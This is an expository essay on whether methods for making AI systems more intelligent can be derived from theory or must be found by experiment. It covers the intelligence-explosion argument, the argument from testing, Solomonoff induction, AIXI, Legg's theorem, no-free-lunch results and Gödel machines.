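# Whether methods for raising intelligence can be derived from theory, and how far this limits AI self-improvement

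## What would it mean to derive a method for raising intelligence?

Engineers can use the laws of mechanics and the measured properties of steel and concrete to calculate the load at which a beam will fail, so they don't have to build many bridges to find a design that stands. Drug development relies mostly on testing. Chemists screen large numbers of compounds for a useful effect, and the promising ones are tested in animals and then in people, with most failing along the way. Biology helps researchers decide where to look, but they need trials to find out whether a drug works.

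Research in artificial intelligence (AI) sits somewhere between these two trades. Its position matters because developers already use AI systems to help build the next ones. If designing a more intelligent machine is like designing a bridge, a clever enough designer could find improvements by reasoning alone, and a machine that thinks faster could find them sooner, but if it is like finding a drug, even a very clever designer has to wait for experimental results.

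At the moment it looks more like the drug. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a proper theory to arrive, but concede that developers still rely on methods "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles". The comparison is imperfect, because the developer of a neural network has its full equations and can record every number inside it as it learns, while no drug company has the equations of the human body. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many interacting parts in a realistic system, which make their joint behaviour very hard to predict even when all the equations are known.

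### Training a network and measuring an improvement

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A large language model has billions of them. To train one, a program feeds the network stretches of text, has it predict what comes next, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. Calculus then gives a slope for each parameter: how much the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

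new value = old value − learning rate × slope

With an old value of 0.80, a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 0.75. The program updates all the parameters this way at once, then repeats the process many thousands of times on fresh text.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer picks before training and that training does not adjust. The developer also picks the architecture (the shape of the formula), the data, the objective and the updating rule. A "better method" in AI usually means a change to one of these choices. Compute is the amount of calculation that training uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

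Developers have two standard ways to measure how much a proposed change helps. One is an ablation, in which they remove the new component from a system that has it, train again, and see how much worse the result is. The other is to calculate the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the change cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 10²¹ FLOP to bring the loss down to 2.5 and the new one takes 4 × 10²⁰, the gain is 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10²⁰), or 2.5. At that level of performance, adopting the change helps as much as having 2.5 times the compute.

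The figure applies at the scale of the test, and a change that helps a small model may help a model a thousand times larger much less, or more. Gains also do not always multiply. A second change with a gain of 2 brings the combined gain to 5 only if the two changes do not overlap. Ablations are used partly to check for such overlap.

Intelligence here means performance across many tasks, so a low loss alone does not establish it. This definition is crude, but it can be measured. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly stipulated that intelligence should be judged wholly by behaviour, which let him postpone disputes about consciousness or real understanding. The crudeness causes a problem that Yampolskiy (2015) observed in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A change to a general-purpose system may help in one area and hurt in another,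 and then it is hard to say whether the new version is an improvement. To judge that, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

### Four grades of theoretical support

People who disagree about whether AI "has a theory" may mean different things by the phrase. This section separates four grades of theoretical support, starting with the most demanding.

- Full derivation. A researcher reasons from known laws or definitions to a method, and predicts its benefit before anyone tries it. This is the bridge.
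- Theory that narrows the search. Reasoning rules out most candidates, or shows which quantities matter, and experiment picks a winner from what remains. A chemist who knows the shape of the protein that a drug must fit is in this position.
- An empirical law. Researchers fit a regularity to measurements and use it to predict new cases, without deriving it from anything deeper. Kepler's laws of planetary motion had this status until Newton. The best-known examples in AI are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. A scaling law can tell a developer roughly what a bigger model of the same kind will achieve. It does not supply the next method.
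- An explanation found afterwards. The method comes first, and the reasons follow. Simon and colleagues give the steam engine as an example, since engines helped to motivate thermodynamics and not the reverse.

An explanation found after a discovery comes too late to help with that discovery, but it can help people make later ones. People invented the aeroplane by trial and error. The aeroplane then helped to motivate aerodynamic theory, which made better aircraft possible. So a field's long record of trial and error does not show that it will always have to work that way.

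### The intelligence explosion and the extendible method

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the classic statement of the idea that machines might take over the work of improving machines. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

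Good did not explain how the machines would find their improvements. He expected the first one to come from the ordinary scientific method of successive approximation, with a mixture of speculation, theory and experiment, and with speculation taking the largest share early on. For the later machines, he declined to guess "what principles they will devise". The founding argument for an intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with machines finding improvements purely by calculation or through repeated trials.

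Chalmers restated the argument in three steps, with its assumptions made explicit. First, people will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Second, somebody will extend it into one more intelligent than any human. Third, that system will begin a series in which each machine designs a better one, ending far above the human level.

The middle step requires the first AI to come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve and that yields more intelligent systems when they do. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers thought machine learning was a good candidate,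 because improving the learning algorithm and letting it run further should produce a more intelligent system.

Machine learning is extendible in the sense that people keep extending it. But Chalmers's condition does not cover how the improver finds an improvement or what resources the search requires. A method could count as extendible whether improving it took an afternoon of reasoning or ten thousand training runs, but the two cases would support very different intelligence explosions.

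The last step also needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack. It could fail if designs need testing, because a designer who is twice as intelligent but has the same number of chips to run tests on may not be twice as productive.

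### Degrees of self-improvement

Good's argument relies on a process now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from the usual picture of an AI that designs and creates a better AI, which does the same in turn. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process keeps accelerating instead of fading out.

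Much software changes itself but falls far short of this. Yampolskiy distinguished three levels. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, which is self-modification without improvement. Other programs improve by tuning themselves to their task, but the gains soon stop. In his example, a program that makes other programs faster is applied to its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster after the first pass, another 3 per cent faster after the second, and no faster after a few more. Only a system that also improves its ability to improve itself reaches the third, recursive level. Inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not.

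The degree of human involvement is a separate question. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers partly by who or what validates each improvement: a person who reviews every change, an automatic check whose outcomes people audit, or the system alone. Nearly all of the work uses automatic checks with human audits and improves a system against a fixed outside standard. The three researchers call recursive self-improvement "open-ended" only when the system also changes the standard or the improvement process itself.

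Companies are less careful with the phrase. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI developers use it whenever AI helps improve a model, while others use it only for full autonomy. No AI system has reached full autonomy, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

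### The argument from testing

The case that experiments hold back self-improvement can be put in four lines:

1. No theory predicts which design changes will make an AI system more intelligent.
2. So each proposed improvement must be tested.
3. Tests take compute and time that more intelligence does not remove.
4. So self-improvement can go no faster than testing allows.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, holds a similar view. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he dismisses the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves as "nonsense", and insists that a self-improving system would have to enhance its own training and hardware and "test it exhaustively in real world settings". He firmly asserts the need for tests, but his assertion is not a reason to think that the need is permanent or that the tests must be exhaustive.

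Optimists about theory dispute premise 1. Simon and colleagues largely accept it as a description of today's practice but reject it as a forecast. The premise is also ambiguous. Few people would object if "no theory" means that nobody can fully derive a better method for a large network. But if it means that theory offers no guidance, it is already false, because scaling laws help developers decide how to divide their compute, and other results let them carry hyperparameters over from small models to large ones. The weaker reading is easier to defend, but it supports only a weaker premise 2, in which developers would still have to test candidate methods, though perhaps only a handful, and on small models.

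Premise 2 can also be challenged in principle. Yampolskiy described systems that would search through possible programs for one they could prove to be better without trying it out. He added that this search is not computationally feasible in practice. He also described an alternative system with enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement, which is much closer to what AI companies are attempting.

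People who expect a fast explosion can grant both of these premises and still reject premise 3, because a better researcher chooses better experiments, learns more from each one and abandons bad ideas sooner. Chalmers similarly wrote that designers need not climb towards higher intelligence by small steps, because they may see a promising region of possible designs some way off and leap straight to it. Good researchers do seem to do this. But without a theory, the designer has only a hunch, and somebody has to test it. The disagreement is over how many tests a very good hunch saves, which some people try to estimate with economic models of research.

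The pace of testing is not fixed, so even someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 should be careful with the conclusion. A change with a compute-equivalent gain of 2.5 lets the same chips train two and a half times as many models to the old standard, so later tests need less compute. The limit in line 4 therefore loosens as methods improve, unless the developer uses the saved compute on larger models, which take more compute to test.

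### A limit on speed and a ceiling on capability

The argument from testing applies only to how fast self-improvement can go, which is easy to confuse with how far it can go.

Chalmers quotes a calculation that shows the difference, from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject who later stopped endorsing the argument. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because they now think twice as fast, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics set no limit. If each round also includes a test that takes three months however fast the designers think, such as making and checking a new chip, the rounds last 27 months, then 15, then 9, then 6, and never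 drop below three. Speed then never becomes infinite, but it still grows fast, approaching a doubling every three months, or a factor of sixteen a year.

Faster testing would get a developer to a ceiling sooner but never past it. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These increases compound to a limit about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers also considered a stricter kind of ceiling, an upper limit on possible intelligence, and thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of one.

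When money is limited, a limit on how fast AI can improve can also limit how far it improves. If each round of improvement needs a test ten times as expensive as the last, a developer with a fixed budget will stop after a few rounds, even though better designs exist. According to Live Science, the Chinese researchers whose preprint prompted Bentley's remarks acknowledge that self-improvement becomes pointless once developing and testing the next model costs more than the model is worth.

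## Does the mathematics of ideal intelligence tell us how to build it?

The argument from testing assumes that no theory predicts which design changes will make an AI system more intelligent. Yet mathematicians have exact definitions of a perfect predictor and a perfect decision-maker. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff described the predictor in 1964, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended it into a decision-maker called AIXI. If developers could derive practical programs from these definitions, they could rely much more on theory to build an intelligent machine, as engineers do when they build a bridge.

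No computer can run either ideal. A theorem from 2006 is probably the best mathematical support for the view that AI must be an experimental subject, but it does not prove that theory cannot supply a practical substitute for these ideals.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff induction is a rule for guessing the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits so far. The restriction to bits costs little, since text, images and measurements all have codes made of bits. The rule has four steps:

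1. Take every computer program whose output begins with the bits seen so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that write a 0 next, and separately the weights of those that write a 1.
4. Divide each sum by the total of the two. The results are the predicted probabilities of a 0 and a 1.

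Suppose the bits so far are 010101, and pretend that only three programs fit, with lengths invented for the example:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 01 over and over | 10 bits | 8/8192 | 0 |
| Write 010101, then 1s for ever | 13 bits | 1/8192 | 1 |
| Write 010101, then 0s for ever | 13 bits | 1/8192 | 0 |

The programs that write a 0 next have nine tenths of the weight, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 90 per cent. If a 0 comes, the program that switches to 1s is eliminated. The repeating program now predicts a 1 and has eight ninths of the remaining weight, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 89 per cent. If a 1 then comes, only the repeating program is left. The real calculation works the same way but covers infinitely many programs.

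The rule comes with a strong guarantee if a computable process, which may include randomness, generates the data. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) explains that the predictor's total expected error over an endless sequence never exceeds the length of the shortest description of that process. More precisely, the limit is the length in bits times ln 2, so a 1,000-bit description limits the total to about 693. Because the total is finite, the predictions must eventually become almost perfect.

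The mathematics yields some design advice without any experiment. It shows that averaging over all the programs is safer than using a simpler predictor that follows only the program with the most weight at the moment. Both methods have a guaranteed limit on total error, but for a process with a 20-bit description, that limit is about 14 for the averaging predictor and about 22 million for the simpler one. Legg and colleagues add that the simpler predictor's actual error is smaller than its limit in many important cases.

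### AIXI

AIXI adds actions and rewards. It is an agent, which means that it acts on its surroundings, observes what happens and receives a number as a reward, over and over. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible without knowing at the start how its surroundings work. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the formula for the action it picks at step t, which looks like this if brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over:

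aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a stands for an action, o for an observation, r for a reward, and m for the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Each q is a program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For one possible future, consisting of actions, observations and rewards, the last sum adds up the weights of every program that would have produced the agent's past and would go on to produce that future. This is Solomonoff's weighting, with the agent's actions as an extra input. The square bracket is the total reward in that future, and multiplying it by the summed weights gives likely futures more influence. The remaining maxima and sums work backwards from the last step to the present. At each step, the sum covers everything the surroundings might do after each action, and the maximum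 picks the action with the best result.

Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses. It quickly learns an accurate model of its surroundings and then uses that model to collect reward.

### Why no computer can run them

Solomonoff's rule needs every program that fits the data. Checking whether a program fits means running it, and some programs run forever without writing the next bit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish a slow program from one that will never finish, so nobody can complete the list of programs that fit.

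A computer can get closer to the right answer by running more programs for longer. But *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that nobody can tell how good the current estimate is, and that the next one may be worse. Anyone who needs a prediction by a deadline has to stop the computation at some point. If a computer procedure decides when to stop, the combination is an ordinary program, and it will fail on some patterns that the ideal would detect.

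AIXI has the same problem, and the number of futures it must weigh also grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Each step multiplies that number by 40 if there are four possible actions and ten possible results. Looking ten steps ahead means weighing 40¹⁰ futures, or about 10¹⁶, and looking twenty steps ahead means about 10³².

Hutter also designed a computable version called AIXItl. It considers only programs up to a chosen length L, gives each a limited computing time T per step, and searches through formal proofs to determine which programs are reliable. There are roughly 2^L programs to consider, so the computing time for each step grows in proportion to T × 2^L. If L is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character line of text, 2^L is about 10³⁰¹. AIXItl is computable because the calculation would eventually end, but it would take far too long to run in practice.

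Cruder versions do run. In 2006 Jan Poland and Hutter tested one that could handle only two-player games with two moves each, and that looked at most eight rounds ahead. It learned simple strategies. Veness and colleagues then built a much more general agent by replacing both of the impossible parts:

- For planning, the agent samples possible futures and does not examine them all. The method extends a 2006 algorithm called UCT, which builds up a tree of imagined futures and estimates from the samples how much reward each branch leads to.
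- For prediction, the agent averages over simple models that guess the next bit from the last few bits, where AIXI would average over all programs. A data-compression technique from 1995, context tree weighting, makes this average cheap to compute.

The agent got encouraging results on various test problems that involved randomness and hidden information. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same agent, describes it as the first practical agent built from the theory.

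The theory helped here by narrowing the search. The designers took from it the division into a planner and a predictor, the averaging over many models, and the extra weight for simple ones. But it did not determine the choice of UCT or context tree weighting, which both existed already. Veness and colleagues write that one could try many approximations, and they settled on theirs and measured how well it did. Their guarantee is also much weaker than AIXI's. The agent will predict well if one of its simple models describes the surroundings well, but the theory does not show when one will.

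Sterkenburg, a philosopher of machine learning, doubts that Solomonoff's ideal gives even this much guidance, partly because a program's length, and therefore its weight, depends on the programming language. A translator lets a program written in one language run in another, so for any two languages the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. He points out that for any prediction program, somebody could devise a language in which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no prediction program. He thinks the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it.

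This is a little harsh, since averaging has a real advantage over picking a favourite, and that result holds in any language. But he is right that the ideal does not rank the practical options. An approximation gives up the one property that made the ideal attractive, success on every computable pattern, and the theory does not show which approximations do better with limited data and time.

### Legg's theorem

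Solomonoff's rule takes four lines to state. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proved that no rule a computer can actually run could be equally short and nearly as powerful.

His proof relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates it with two strings. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long, because there is no pattern to exploit. An endless sequence also has a Kolmogorov complexity if some program can keep printing it forever.

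Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads any finite string of bits and always outputs a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. Legg defines Pₙ as the set of predictors that learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. He sets no limit on their data, memory or computing time.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the earlier bits. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

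One simple predictor guesses 0 for the first bit and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. To defeat it, we make each bit the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, which is easy to continue. A slightly better predictor guesses the bit from two places back, and 0 for the first two bits. It learns constant and alternating sequences, but gets every bit of 11001100… wrong.

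Sterkenburg recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 to attack Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Legg added that the defeating sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program that writes the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short fixed routine that runs it and reverses each guess.

His main theorem is that any predictor in Pₙ must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Such a predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less, so the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity can't be far below n. If n is 10,000 and the flipping routine takes 200 bits, every member of Pₙ needs at least 9,800 bits. A short program can learn some very complex sequences, such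 as a million coin tosses followed by only 0s, but it can't learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

Members of Pₙ exist, and the simplest has a complexity only slightly above n. Legg's example contains the number of programs up to n bits long that keep writing output forever. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have written k + 1 bits, then copies the next bit from one that matches the data. This number takes about n bits to write down, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. A designer has no general way to compute it, because that would mean solving Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever stop.

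### The limit on proof

Legg then proved that powerful predictors cannot be identified mathematically. His argument follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that some truths have no proof in a given formal system. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and here it is assumed never to prove anything false.

1. Choose a large n, such as a million. Write a search program that goes through every possible proof in the system, one after another, looking for a proof that some program belongs to Pₙ. When it finds one, it prints that program and stops.
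2. The search program is short. It has to contain the axioms, the rules, some code for listing proofs, and the number n. Writing down a million takes only about 20 bits. Say that the search program comes to 1,000 bits.
3. If the search ever succeeds, those 1,000 bits are a complete recipe for the predictor that it prints. So the predictor's complexity is at most about 1,000 bits.
4. But every member of Pₙ has a complexity of about a million bits or more. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the system contains no proof that any program belongs to Pₙ.

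The same reasoning works for every n well above the length of the search program in bits. For reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000", which is tiny for a program, though he does not show the calculation.

Legg concluded that building very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extended this to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will lead to rewards. Legg and colleagues repeated the conclusion in 2008, and wrote that there was no hope for a computable algorithm that can learn any computable data.

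If Legg is right, the first premise of the argument from testing will always hold for the most general systems. Greater intelligence would not change this, because the same theorem applies to a superintelligent machine that reasons from a fixed set of axioms.

### Which sequences are hard to learn

Legg's own paper contains the best reason for caution. He proved that one short, fixed program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate in a reasonable time. Given n bits of data, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, finds the first whose output matches the data, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. Once n is large enough, this works for any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach. A limit that grows much faster than 2ⁿ would also work.

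So the sequences that require complex predictors are impractical to compute. In each one, there are infinitely many values of n for which reaching the nth bit takes at least 2ⁿ steps. If 100 is one of those values, a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to reach the 100th bit. Such sequences seem unlikely to turn up in text, images or scientific measurements.

This removes much of the theorem's force, but it does not give developers a usable method. After only 50 bits of data, the short program may have to run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or around 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. Developers need a predictor that learns quickly from limited data on limited hardware. Legg's definition of Pₙ doesn't limit data or computing time, so his main theorem doesn't address what makes AI difficult. He accepts that a realistic theory would have to limit the resources of the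 predictors as well as the sequences, and account for how quickly the predictors learn. He expects this problem to be much harder to analyse, and it may be, but he hasn't proved that it is insoluble.

A version of the theorem also applies to predictors with limited time, because flipping a guess takes almost no work. A predictor that needs a second for each guess will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more than a second per bit to generate. So no predictor can succeed on every sequence that takes about as long to generate as its own guesses. But the sequence in the proof is generated by running a copy of the predictor and reversing each guess. An opponent in a game could behave like that if it had the predictor's code, but the weather could not.

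Membership of Pₙ also requires something that no physical machine can do. Take the sequence 1 01 001 0001 00001…, in which each run of 0s is one longer than the last. A short program generates it, so every member of Pₙ must learn it unless n is very small. A computer with a fixed amount of memory cannot, and neither can a human brain, because the runs eventually become too long to count. People nevertheless regard humans as intelligent, so developers don't need to establish that a system belongs to Pₙ.

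### Proving, finding and testing

Legg's last theorem proves that nobody can prove that a program is a very powerful predictor, that is, a member of Pₙ. He describes it as showing that it is impossible to find such predictors using mathematics, but a designer could write one down, for good theoretical reasons, without being able to prove that it belongs to Pₙ.

Experiments cannot establish that a predictor belongs to Pₙ either, because membership is a claim about every sequence up to a certain complexity, and about every bit from some point onwards. Even a billion predictions, right or wrong, don't show whether a predictor will learn a sequence, since the definition allows any finite number of mistakes and requires only that they eventually stop. An experimenter can't even list the sequences to test, again because of Turing's result. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer experiment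 to theory, since neither can confirm the property it concerns.

Theory can establish weaker properties than membership of Pₙ. A bridge engineer shows that a design will carry the loads it is likely to meet, without proving that it will carry every possible load. Likewise, a theory of AI might predict that a new updating rule will reach the same loss with half the compute on ordinary text. Legg's argument does not rule this out. The Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps, needs proofs about particular changes, not about membership of Pₙ.

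One common reply to Legg is that a simple learning rule can gain complexity from data. The code a designer writes to train a large language model is short, but training it on data can produce a network of ten billion parameters, which takes up 160 billion bits when each parameter is stored at 16 bits.

This fails as an objection to the theorem. Legg's predictors can already see as much of the sequence as they like, so a short learning program still counts as a short predictor even with everything it learns from the sequence, and some fairly simple sequence defeats it. Legg remarks that a predictor can't get the extra information it needs for the hardest sequences by observing them. Training on other data first would make the predictor more complex, but wouldn't guarantee that it picked up the right information.

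The reply works better as an objection to Legg's conclusion. He argues that powerful predictors must be complex, that complex things are hard to analyse, and that people will therefore have to experiment. A trained network is complex and hard to analyse, but the method that produced it may be quite simple, and a developer wants to improve the method. People can know a lot about how a learning rule behaves without understanding every network it produces, much as a biologist can understand natural selection without knowing the anatomy of every species.

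Legg rules out finding a short program and proving that it can learn everything up to a high level of complexity. His further claim, that the field must become experimental, rests on the difficulty of analysing complex programs. Such programs are hard to analyse today, but there is no proof that they must remain so.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to pose another problem for theory. They state that all learning algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. People often cite them to argue that a general-purpose learning method is impossible, and that designers must fit each algorithm to its subject.

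The version in Lattimore and Hutter concerns classification, where an algorithm sees some labelled examples and has to label the rest. Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, which makes eight possible cases. The algorithm learns that two particular mushrooms are edible. Two cases still fit, one with the last mushroom edible and one with it poisonous. If all eight cases were equally likely at first, the algorithm has learned nothing about the last mushroom, and any guess will be wrong half the time. With ten possible labels, it would be wrong nine times in ten. More examples do not help, because the remaining cases always divide evenly among the possible labels for each unseen item.

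The weak point is the assumption that all cases are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter observe that if the sky had been blue for the last 1,000 years, this assumption would still make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. People don't reason this way, and nothing we know about the world suggests they should.

Kolmogorov complexity helps show how strange the assumption is. N objects with two possible labels each can be labelled in 2ᴺ ways. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one labelling in a thousand can be described in under N − 10 bits. The rest are practically indistinguishable from coin tosses. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems that, unlike real ones, have no pattern, and it is no surprise that every algorithm does equally badly on those.

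Lattimore and Hutter tried to turn this reply into a theorem. They gave each labelling its Solomonoff weight, so that simple ones count for more, and proved that some algorithm then does better than chance. They call the result "extremely weak". The algorithm in their proof guesses 1 for the remaining objects when every training label is a 1, and otherwise does no worse than a coin toss, so its whole advantage comes from the case in which all the labels are the same. They also describe an algorithm that does well on all structured problems, but it needs well-chosen training data, and a computer can only approach its answers in the limit.

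Lattimore and Hutter cite earlier work showing that all algorithms still tie even under some unequal weightings. A learning method succeeds when its built-in preferences, called its inductive bias, match the structure of the problems it is used on.

Neural networks may have a suitable bias. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment in which Chris Mingard and colleagues gave networks random parameters and recorded which functions resulted. Using an ordinary data-compression method to measure simplicity, they found that simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, roughly in line with Solomonoff's weights. This might help explain why trained networks do well on real data, though people had been using such networks successfully for years before this explanation was found. Sterkenburg also warns against treating this preference for simple functions as the universal one from Solomonoff's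 theory. It is a preference for one kind of simplicity, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

Deriving learning methods from theory may still be possible, but a designer would need some measured facts about the structure of text, images or scientific problems before calculating which method will learn them fastest. Those facts have to come from the data because Solomonoff's weights do not contain them. Bridge engineers also depend on measurements, and they can use one measurement of the strength of steel in thousands of designs.

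## Can a machine prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

Legg's theorem does not rule out a machine proving that a particular change to its own program would be an improvement. If a machine could find such proofs, it could adopt changes without testing them, and premise 2 of the argument from testing would fail. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Nobody has built a complete one, and the best-known systems now named after it use tests instead of proofs.

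### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the outside world and could be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs. Both are stored in memory that the machine can overwrite, so it can change any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements that it takes as true without proof. They cover five subjects:

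- The hardware. These axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One of them might state that the counter pointing to the next instruction goes up by one at every step unless the program jumps.
- The machine's own starting software, bit by bit. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- The environment. These axioms contain whatever the designer knows about how the world reacts to the machine's actions. They can be exact rules or broad assumptions.
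- The goal. These axioms define which inputs count as reward, what each computation costs, and how to add everything up. A typical goal is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.
- Ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability.

The machine then repeats four steps:

1. The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. These programs can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record something they have read from the machine's memory as a fact. They have no way to add an invalid line.
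2. Besides the proof, each program can write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is the target theorem, which has the form u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(carry on at time t). Here u is the expected total reward from then on. The time t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes a moment.
4. If the line matches, the machine runs the rewrite. If not, the search goes on.

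"Carry on" covers everything the machine would do later, including any better rewrite it would find. Suppose the present software would earn 90 units of reward if it never changed, and a rewrite available now would earn 100. With another hour of searching, the machine would find a rewrite worth 120, even after the delay. Carrying on is then worth 120, so the target theorem is false for the first rewrite, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

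When the machine rewrites itself, switching immediately is therefore better than waiting for anything the search would otherwise have found. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal and proves this relative to the axioms, goal and proof searcher the machine started with, assuming the axioms are consistent. The new program has to be better than continuing the search, but it needn't be the best possible program.

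This design reduces testing but doesn't eliminate it. The machine might prove that an experiment is worth running, then rewrite the program that controls its actions to run the experiment. Schmidhuber lets the proof searcher record observations partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

### What stops it in practice

The proofs can be short in a simple world. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that starts with AIXItl as its acting program, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. AIXItl spends an enormous amount of time setting itself up before it acts. A few axioms about the lever are enough for a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

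In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is eight in the evening, the fridge is empty, and the shops close at half past eight. He expects the machine to prove easily that it should leave for the supermarket now and plan the details later. But a formal proof of even this everyday decision needs axioms about closing times, the length of the journey and the chance that the shop has food.

Nobody can write the corresponding axioms for a change to a large language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software. A seemingly helpful addition, such as a testing tool, may suit one set-up but confuse the agent in another, and its effect depends on the model's training. To prove that the tool helps, a machine would need a theory that predicts the model's behaviour from its training. Schmidhuber ends his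 paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add to the axioms to make his machine practical.

Long proofs are another obstacle. The searcher halves a proof-writing program's share of time for each extra bit of length. If the right program is 50 bits long and needs about 1,000 steps, the searcher reaches it within roughly 2⁶¹ steps, or about two seconds on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. If the program is 100 bits long, which is about twelve characters of text, the same computer may need 80 million years. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find the proof for that change. AI systems have become much better at finding formal proofs since 2003, so this obstacle may shrink, although a better prover still can't supply missing axioms.

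Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some real improvements may also have no proof, and a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove is useful. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who argues that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people do a lot without proofs. AI developers adopt changes because they did well in tests, and few come with a proof that they will help.

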